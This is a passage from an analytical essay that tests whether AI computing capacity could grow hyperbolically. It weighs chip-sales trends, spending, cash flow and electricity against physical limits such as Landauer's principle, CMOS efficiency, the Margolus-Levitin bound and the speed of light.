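The sales figures start from company accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's reported quarterly AI chip revenue between chip models, then uses estimated prices to estimate how many of each it sold. If every price estimate were 10% too high, the counts would be too low but the growth rate would be unaffected, whereas an error that grew over time would change the growth rate.

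In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential to the computing capacity sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it analyzed the 2023 surge separately and found that capacity sold each quarter had grown about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The doubling time had therefore roughly doubled, whereas it would have shrunk if growth were hyperbolic.

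Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Capacity sold each quarter has doubled about three times since the start of 2024. On a hyperbola with r = 2, three doublings would cut the doubling time from nine months to about five weeks, but no drop close to that size has occurred. With r = 1.1, the doubling time would fall only to about seven months, a change too small to detect in such short and uneven data. The sales data therefore rule out a fast hyperbola over these years but not a very gradual one.

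None of these rates comes near this reference's threshold for an effective explosion, a doubling about every 37 days. Even during the 2023 surge, sales took almost four times that long to double. At the rate since 2024, a thousandfold rise in quarterly sales would take about seven and a half years.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. This is faster than most of the trends in the table, but it measures the total work in a training run, so it can also rise when developers train for longer or use more of the machines they already have.

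### How product cycles and starting dates change the answer

AI chips improve in generations, so a measured growth rate depends heavily on the start date. These totals sum the chip models in Epoch AI's January 2026 data for the third quarter of each year, in H100-equivalents.

| Third quarter of | All makers in the data | Growth over the year | Nvidia alone | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
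| 2022 | 74,000 | – | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3 times | 343,000 | 4.6 times |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5 times | 832,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9 times | 2.37 million | 2.9 times |

Growth for all makers combined slowed every year. Nvidia's growth slowed sharply and then recovered in 2025, when its Blackwell generation replaced the H100. The two columns differ partly because data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, which makes total growth that year look faster than it was.

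The missing data also affect the estimate of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because it estimated that the three companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own table, they account for about 25% of the capacity sold in that quarter. If their share had been the same in 2022 and 2023, the growth rate would be about 2.9 times a year, which is still within the published interval.

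An earlier starting date also lowers the estimate. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. A trend that starts in 2022 gives much more weight to the surge that followed ChatGPT.

Product cycles distort price-performance trends even more. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a rate that would take about 12 years to double it. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. These gains correspond to doubling times of 3.3 years and 1.1 years. A straight line through these two doubling times reaches zero in mid-2025, so a hyperbola fitted to them would have predicted infinite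 performance per dollar before the end of that year.

The record for the largest data centre rises in steps too. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten record-holding sites or expansions since August 2024, when the AI company SpaceXAI launched its Colossus 1 data centre. The record computing capacity rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000 in under two years. Because there were so few points, Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors in the capacities and opening dates. In most of the results, the record grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 5.1 a year. Epoch AI describes this range as illustrative rather than a true confidence interval.

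Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July 2026, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and to hold it for more than a year. Larger sites should then raise the record to about 3.7 million by January 2028. The record would show almost no growth from July 2026 to the summer of 2027, but would double about every ten months if measured from July 2026 to January 2028. Growth could therefore appear to collapse or recover under the same building programme, depending on which opening dates the measurement includes.

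### What counts as an operation

A chip's measured speed also depends on the numbers it works with. It can do more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits, and chip makers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip half of the calculations because their inputs are zero.

In the 2023 dispute, the author's table listed the speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card as about 83 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A critic replied that this was the speed of its general-purpose circuits on longer numbers. The card's specialised AI circuits could reach 661 trillion on 8-bit numbers, or 1,321 trillion with the skipped calculations. The highest figure is 16 times the lowest for the same card at the same price. That is four doublings, or about seven years of progress in price-performance at recent rates.

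A change of number format partway through a record can look like rapid growth. Suppose an old chip does 1,000 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and is no faster on 8-bit numbers, while a new one does 2,000 on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's count of 8-bit operations, which it uses for sales and data centres, would double. Its price-performance figures would not change, because for those it multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. Which measure is better depends on whether AI models work as well with the shorter numbers.

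Gains from shorter numbers also arrive unevenly and can't continue forever. In past cycles, new formats took three to four years to come into widespread use, according to Epoch AI. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a single bit is left.

Capacity grows much faster than price-performance mainly because buyers have been spending more, not because of formats or product cycles. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Quarterly purchases of computing performance doubled about 5.3 times over that period. Larger budgets account for four of those doublings, and better price-performance for the other 1.3.

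## How much money and electricity further doublings need

An effective explosion takes ten doublings of computing capacity. How long capacity can stay on its recent trend depends largely on how long buyers can keep raising their budgets, and each doubling also takes more electricity. Spending on AI computing could double only about seven more times before it equalled the output of the world economy, and AI's power needs could double about seven times before they equalled the world's current electricity generation.

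### Checking the split against 2026 budgets

In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, about 77% more than in 2025. With price-performance growing 49% a year, the capacity bought should grow in a year by a factor of

1.77 × 1.49 ≈ 2.6

This is close to the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured in quarterly sales of AI capacity since 2024. Spending accounts for about 60% of the doublings and price-performance for the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) does a similar calculation with lower growth rates, 70% a year for spending and the longer-run 30% a year for price-performance, and projects that capacity will double or triple each year.

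The budgets have changed little since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined planned spending at $720–745 billion as of July and $720–740 billion as of October.

The agreement is partly luck, because capital spending covers much more than chips. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Amazon's total of $78.7 billion for that quarter included only $51.1 billion for its cloud business. Companies other than these four also buy AI chips.

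The calculation works only if chips take a steady share of these budgets, but their share rose in the early years of the boom. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending on AI chips grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, while capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Some of the growth in capacity therefore came from shifting money to chips from other parts of these budgets, which can't continue once chips take most of the money.

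### Seven doublings to the size of the world economy

According to Epoch AI, yearly capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Seven doublings would raise a 1% share to 128%. The table shows how long that would take if spending started at its present level and doubled on each schedule.

| Capacity doubles every | At constant price-performance | With price-performance rising 49% a year |
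|---|---|---|
| Year | 7 years | 16½ years |
| Month | 7 months | 7 months and 11 days |
| Day | 7 days | 7 days and 16 minutes |

Better chips more than double the time available under yearly doubling, but they hardly matter on the faster schedules. At its recent growth of 70% a year, AI spending would equal world output in about nine years. The real limit is lower, because the world invests only about a quarter of what it produces and consumes the rest. Keeping AI spending within that quarter would remove two of the seven doublings.

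The table makes the faster schedules look easier than they would be, because buyers would have to duplicate the whole existing stock in the first month or day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, duplicating the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI capacity sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $1.5 trillion.

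Under monthly doubling, the first four months would cost $1.5 trillion, $3 trillion, $6 trillion and $12 trillion. The world economy produces roughly $10 trillion a month, so the fourth month would cost more than the world produces in that time. Under daily doubling, the first day would cost more than four days of world output. A thousandfold rise in capacity would cost about $1,500 trillion at this price, more than the world produces in a decade.

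One company can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would grow from 20% to about 80% within five years.

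After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. At recent gains in price-performance, industry spending would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed world output in less than five years. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically.

If spending instead stopped growing, annual purchases of computing capacity would still double every 1.7 years because of improving price-performance. They now double every nine months.

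### Spending more than the business earns

The largest buyers have already reached a nearer limit, the cash their businesses generate (operating cash flow). Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 23% a year since the second quarter of 2023, while their capital spending had grown about 70% a year. If both trends continued, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date could move that estimate a quarter either way.

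The forecast was about right. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash. Their capital spending exceeded their cash flow for the first time in records going back to 2011. Cash flow rose 29% from a year earlier, faster than Epoch AI's trend, but capital spending doubled.

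The companies remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares to cover capital spending that exceeds their cash flow. According to FactSet (2026), their new debt rose from 9% of capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares. If Epoch AI's trends for capital spending and cash flow continued for two years after spending overtook cash flow, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow, and lenders and investors would have to supply almost half the money.

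Investors have become less patient. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after their third-quarter results. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Forecasts for 2027 still show growth, but at a slower rate. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026. With price-performance up 49%, the capacity they add would double. Bank of America's estimate of $1,163 billion, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), would allow added capacity to grow by a factor of up to about 2.4. Such forecasts can be far too low. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about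 $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

There is also good evidence that lenders will finance more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

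Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Part of the difference comes from the order in which lenders are repaid. Google gave similar support to the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next doubling or two, but the financing deals depend on guarantees from suppliers whose resources are limited. Google's parent, Alphabet, had a cash deficit of $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Borrowing also only lets companies spend future income sooner, so world output still limits how much they can spend in total.

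### Seven doublings of electricity

Epoch AI estimates AI's power needs by multiplying the number of chips sold by the most power each can draw, then by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

Actual consumption is lower, because many chips sit idle or wait for installation. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and all data centres about 1.5%. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours that year. World consumption was therefore about 32,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 3,700 gigawatts.

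Seven doublings would take 30 gigawatts to 3,840, slightly more than this average. Starting from actual consumption, it would take between seven and eight doublings to reach the average. If chips became no more efficient, AI would need all of today's electricity after about seven years of yearly doubling, seven months of monthly doubling or seven days of daily doubling.

Efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. This would extend the yearly schedule from seven years to almost 14, but the monthly schedule by only nine days. A thousandfold rise in capacity at today's efficiency would need about 30,000 gigawatts, eight times what the world generates.

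The largest data centres show the same gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with seven months for computing capacity. At these rates, computing capacity per watt at record sites rose about 43% a year.

Growth in the power capacity of the largest AI data centre may now be slowing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The largest planned site on the list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 16 months. But the list includes only sites already under construction, and developers can finish a large one in under two years,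 so a bigger site could still be built by then.

After three more doublings, a single site would need more power than the largest American power plant produces, which is about 7 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects companies to avoid this by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable.

Forecasters disagree about how fast total demand will grow. Ostrovsky writes that data-centre power needs have roughly doubled every year, and that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Running at that power all year, they would use about 876 terawatt-hours. In its central case, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects only 950 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centres in 2030, about 3% of electricity demand.

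Some of this gap arises because data centres don't always run at full capacity, but most of it comes from different expectations about growth. The IEA expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If efficiency also improved by 40% a year, the computing that this electricity could power would grow about 16-fold over the same period. It would double every 15 months, which is clearly slower than now.

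### Memory chips and grid connections

The IEA expects slower growth partly because companies can't immediately buy some of the things that data centres need, even if they have the money. One is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds the data AI processors are working on. A shortage developed over the six months or so before the IEA's report, and the agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

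When supply is this tight, some extra spending raises prices instead of adding capacity. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, less than analysts expected, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

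Grid connections are another bottleneck, especially in the United States. Many developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas, but satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a data centre without a grid connection must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, to keep power reliable when demand swings. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders jumped 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply about 15–27 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030.

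Ostrovsky is more optimistic about electricity. Power costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other customers for power or build its own supply. SpaceXAI (then called xAI) brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines. If American data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already do this if it were easy.

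Adding even 76 gigawatts to the 30 gigawatts of 2025 would bring the total to 106, short of the 120 needed for two doublings. At constant efficiency, monthly doubling would use up the added power in less than two months. The first month alone would require building more than 200 sites the size of SpaceXAI's 140-megawatt one, each in about a quarter of the time that site took.

### What monthly doubling would take

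The strongest financial case for faster growth is that AI will soon pay for itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and passed $47 billion by May. It doubled about every seven and a half weeks that quarter, a pace Epoch AI calls almost certainly unsustainable. The whole industry's revenue would have to grow nearly twice as fast as Anthropic's did that quarter to pay for doubling computing capacity every month.

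Spending on monthly doubling would also reach a ceiling within months. Customers pay AI companies out of their own incomes, so higher AI revenue can move money into computing from other uses, but total spending can't exceed what the world produces. Monthly doubling could last a year only if the economy that makes the computers grew nearly as fast as computing capacity. Even with price-performance rising 49% a year, spending would have to multiply by about 2,750 in twelve months.

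Automated construction could raise the ceiling by increasing output, which Hadshar, Davidson and Binder estimate might at first double every year. If spending on computing grew at that rate and price-performance kept improving at its present pace, the capacity added each year would grow about threefold annually, doubling every seven or eight months. Full automation would then let computing keep growing slightly faster than it does today, long after the present economy could no longer fund that growth.

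For computing capacity to double every month, either the automated economy would have to double about twelve times as fast as in those first estimates, or price-performance would have to double every month instead of every 1.7 years.

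## What physics allows

An automated economy could supply far more money and electricity than today's, but physics would still limit its computers. Erasing information releases heat, a given amount of energy can support only a limited number of operations a second, and nothing travels faster than light. These limits rule out infinite capacity at any date but allow dozens more doublings, which the faster schedules would use up within months or years.

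### The heat released by erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information turns at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy into heat. T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

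The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* attributes this to the laws that govern a closed physical system, which never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before, the old value must remain somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An AND gate also loses information, because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. A NOT gate loses none, since its input can be worked out from its output. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must release this much heat.

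Experiments support Landauer's limit. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe building a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two wells in a trap. The average heat from erasing the bit fell to Landauer's minimum only when they erased it slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes other confirmations, including one with a single atom.

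Turning this into a limit on computing requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes about 10 for 8-bit numbers. The operation turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the rest is an allowance for intermediate steps. The same reasoning gives about 20 erasures for a FLOP on 16-bit numbers, and so a maximum of about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is lower by a factor of about 12 million, or between 23 and 24 doublings.

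Practical computers would probably stop becoming more efficient before they reached the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* expected reliable computers to use more than 100kT per erased bit, because random thermal motion would otherwise cause too many errors. A limit of 100kT is 144 times the minimum and would remove about seven of the doublings.

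### How far today's transistors can go

Nearly all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, whose energy efficiency will stop improving well short of Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS processors can become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100, a gain of 7.7 doublings.

They add up the two main ways in which a chip uses energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

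energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × W × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. In the second term, c is the capacitance of a given length of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, W is the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V is the voltage.

Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch and allow shorter wires, but the capacitance per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals, and the insulating materials that would lower the capacitance are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Lowering the voltage also saves energy, but below about 0.2 volts the current that leaks through idle transistors starts to cancel the saving.

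Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, drew many random combinations and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale, which gave a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. At the 4-bit limit, each operation would still release about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

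The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The remaining room for improvement over the H100 could therefore be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or between five and ten doublings.

It also assumes that chips remain digital, run near room temperature, store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from processing, and lose the energy stored in a transistor every time it switches. Optical, analogue and reversible computers break one or more of these assumptions, so they might exceed the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues still used the 2023 estimate in 2025.

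Chips made since the H100 have already achieved part of this improvement. If efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year, 7.7 doublings will take 16 years. If it doubles every 2.7 years, the slower trend that Ho and colleagues report for the years since 2000, they will take about 21 years. Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, today's transistors would reach their efficiency ceiling between about 2038 and 2043.

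A limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance, because electricity costs money. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at industrial prices. If the chip became free, the same budget would buy only 11 times as much computing. If free chips also reached the efficiency limit, it would buy about 2,300 times as much, or 11 doublings. At the recent pace of improvement in price-performance, that would take roughly 19 years. Going further would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

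### Waste heat on Earth and in orbit

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, not counting the equipment around them. That is far too little to warm the planet noticeably, but with exponential growth it would eventually be enough.

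The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates roughly the same amount into space. If computers added heat equal to 1% of this, the extra would average about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is around 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and would eventually warm the planet by a little under 2°C. At today's efficiency, AI chips would produce this much heat after 17 doublings of computing capacity. If their efficiency first rose to the CMOS ceiling, it would take about 24½ doublings.

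This calculation applies to power from nuclear reactors, fossil fuels or satellites that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground mostly turn sunlight into heat that the ground would have produced anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more sunlight than the bare ground would. Solar power therefore allows more computing for the same warming, but the panels compete for land with farms and forests.

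Computers in orbit would release their heat directly into space. In a suitable orbit they would also receive almost constant sunlight, at about 1,360 watts per square metre. But with no air or water to carry heat away, they could lose it only as thermal radiation. A perfectly black surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators that emit from both sides. It would also need over three square kilometres of solar panels at 22% efficiency.

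Moving computers to orbit gives them access to more energy, but doesn't increase the number of operations they can perform per joule. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, a factor equal to 31 doublings.

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer running at 150 K in the cold of space could erase twice as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. But radiated heat falls with the fourth power of temperature, so the colder computer would need 16 times the radiator area to shed the same heat. Even at 300 K, computers using the Sun's whole output would need a radiating surface as large as a sphere with 1.7 times the radius of Earth's orbit, which is bigger than the orbit of Mars.

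### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything could escape Landauer's limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs, are enough for any computation. One method is to run the program forwards while keeping a record of every step, copy the answer, and then run the program backwards to clear the record. In Lloyd's account, the computer takes energy from a store such as a battery, uses it to operate a gate, and then returns it.

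Reversible computing works at small scale. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment in which moving electric charge across a resistor without erasing information lost much less energy than kT ln 2. Engineers have also built reversible circuits that use considerably less energy than conventional ones.

But reversible computing takes more time and hardware. Running the program backwards roughly doubles the number of operations, and the record takes up memory. A computer can save memory by keeping less of the record, but then it has to repeat more steps.

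The circuits must also run slowly. In the simplest designs, the energy lost per operation is proportional to speed, so a device at half speed loses half as much energy on each operation. It also does half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. The same power supply can then run four times as many devices, which together do twice as much computation.

Each doubling of capacity at constant power therefore takes four times as much hardware. Ten doublings would take about a million times as many devices, each running at a thousandth of the original speed. Reversible computing would relieve the energy shortage but require factories to make far more hardware. It would also slow each AI researcher, and the research loop accelerates most easily when individual researchers get faster.

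Errors also limit reversible computers, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. If one operation in a million went wrong, a reversible computer would still release at least a millionth of Landauer's minimum per operation. That would allow up to 20 doublings beyond the limit for conventional computers, if someone could build enough hardware.

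### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Even a computer that released no heat would have a maximum speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system needs at least

t = h/4E

to change from one state into another that is completely distinguishable from it. E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer has to make such a change to flip a bit, so its energy limits its speed.

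Margolus and Levitin showed that a system's average energy limits its speed. Earlier results had used the spread of the energy, which can be enormous even when the average is modest, so they left open the possibility of unlimited speed at a fixed average energy.

The minimum time h/4E applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A long series of different states takes at least twice as long per step, so one extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. This is 200 billion times the FLOP/s that the world's AI chips perform. The joule only has to be present in the computer and isn't used up, whereas Landauer's limit concerns energy that turns into heat.

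Real computers are unlikely to reach this speed exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies which systems can, and rules out any in which noise gives every possible state some probability, as happens in thermal equilibrium at any temperature above absolute zero.

In 2000 Lloyd used the theorem to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were available as energy, the computer would have about 9 × 10^16 joules (from E = mc²) and could perform at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10^50, operations a second. The total doesn't depend on the design, because dividing the energy among more processors slows each one by the same factor.

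Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only about one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He therefore thought the machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. It would contain about 10^25 nuclei, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would let each bit change about 10^15 times a second. That gives 10^40 operations a second, 50 billion times fewer than the first machine but still far more than all the world's AI chips can perform.

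### Counting doublings to each ceiling

The table starts from the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, that Epoch AI reported on 8 January 2026. The dates show when each schedule would reach the ceiling if it had started that day. Calculations based on Landauer's limit assume a temperature of 300 K and 20 bit erasures per FLOP, with all the power going to the chips.

| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings | Doubling yearly | Doubling monthly | Doubling daily |
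|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible CMOS chips on today's power | 3 × 10^24 | 7.7 | 2033 | August 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
| Best possible CMOS chips, with heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 3.5 × 10^29 | 24.5 | 2050 | January 2028 | 1 February 2026 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth, at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^36 | 47.5 | 2073 | December 2029 | 24 February 2026 |
| The Sun's whole output, at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10^45 | 78.6 | 2104 | July 2032 | 27 March 2026 |
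| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5.4 × 10^50 | 94.9 | 2120 | December 2033 | 12 April 2026 |

The final physical limit is about 95 doublings away. Reaching it would take 95 years if computing capacity doubled every year, 8 years if it doubled every month, or 95 days if it doubled every day. Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach the limit, but he started from a single computer from around the year 2000 instead of all the world's computers, and he used a longer doubling time.

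Errors in the starting figure hardly matter. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, which would bring every ceiling only half a doubling closer. If a ceiling were wrong by a factor of 1,000, its date would move by ten years under yearly doubling, but by only ten days under daily doubling.

Lloyd's figure needs the largest correction because he counts single logic operations, such as flipping one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 4,800 transistors. At about six transistors per gate, one multiplication takes roughly 800 logic operations. Measured in FLOP/s, the limit is therefore closer to 85 doublings away.

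Lloyd's one-kilogram machine can outperform computers powered by the entire Sun because it erases almost no information. If it erased a bit with every operation at room temperature, it would need about 4,000 times the Sun's power output.

The two sunlight rows are also generous. Collecting all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would leave none for plants, and the chips would have to erase bits using the theoretical minimum energy. Davidson and colleagues allow AI to use only 10–30% of electricity and assume that the economy could capture about 3,000 times as much energy on Earth as it does now. Combined with their estimate for chip technology, this gives about 37 doublings on Earth and about 66 with the Sun's whole output.

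Growth at the present rate would also reach these limits within a lifetime. If the stock doubled every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's latest sales trend, 7.7 doublings would take less than 6 years and 47.5 doublings would take about 36 years.

### Why expansion into space can't stay exponential

Once a civilisation uses the whole output of the Sun, it can get more energy by expanding to other stars. But it can't expand faster than light. After t years, it can have reached only the stars within t light-years, a sphere with a volume of

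(4/3)π(ct)³

where c is the speed of light. If matter is spread evenly, the energy within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Since Margolus and Levitin's limit allows only a fixed number of operations per second for each joule, computing capacity can't grow faster than that in the long run either.

A volume that grows as the cube of time takes longer and longer to double. It doubles whenever the elapsed time increases by 26%, so the next doubling takes 26 years after a century of expansion, 260 years after a millennium and 260,000 years after a million years. Even slow exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so no fixed doubling time can last forever.

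The change comes early, because the proportional growth rate of a cube, 3/t, falls below that of an exponential after about 4.3 doubling times. For yearly doubling, this happens at a radius of 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. For monthly doubling, it happens at about 4.3 light-months, a radius that contains no star other than the Sun.

According to Ord, our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so using all of them instead of just the Sun would allow between 37 and 38 more doublings. Doubling every year would require all these stars within 38 years, but light takes more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Fewer than a thousand stars lie within 38 light-years, enough for at most ten doublings, and most of them are much dimmer than the Sun.

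The speed of light also limits growth on Earth. After 31 doublings on the four-year hyperbola, the next would have to finish within about 30 milliseconds, but light needs 43 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter. A factory could not receive a design from the other side of the planet in time. Signal delays would therefore end the hyperbola well before computers used all the Earth's sunlight.

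Shrinking a machine shortens its signal delays but can't eliminate them. At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 billion steps a second, light travels 16 centimetres per step. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer couldn't shrink below about 10^−27 metres without becoming a black hole. Even at that size, a signal would take time to cross it. A finite-time singularity requires the duration of a trip round the research loop to shrink to zero, but no trip can be shorter than this delay.

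### A limit on all future computation

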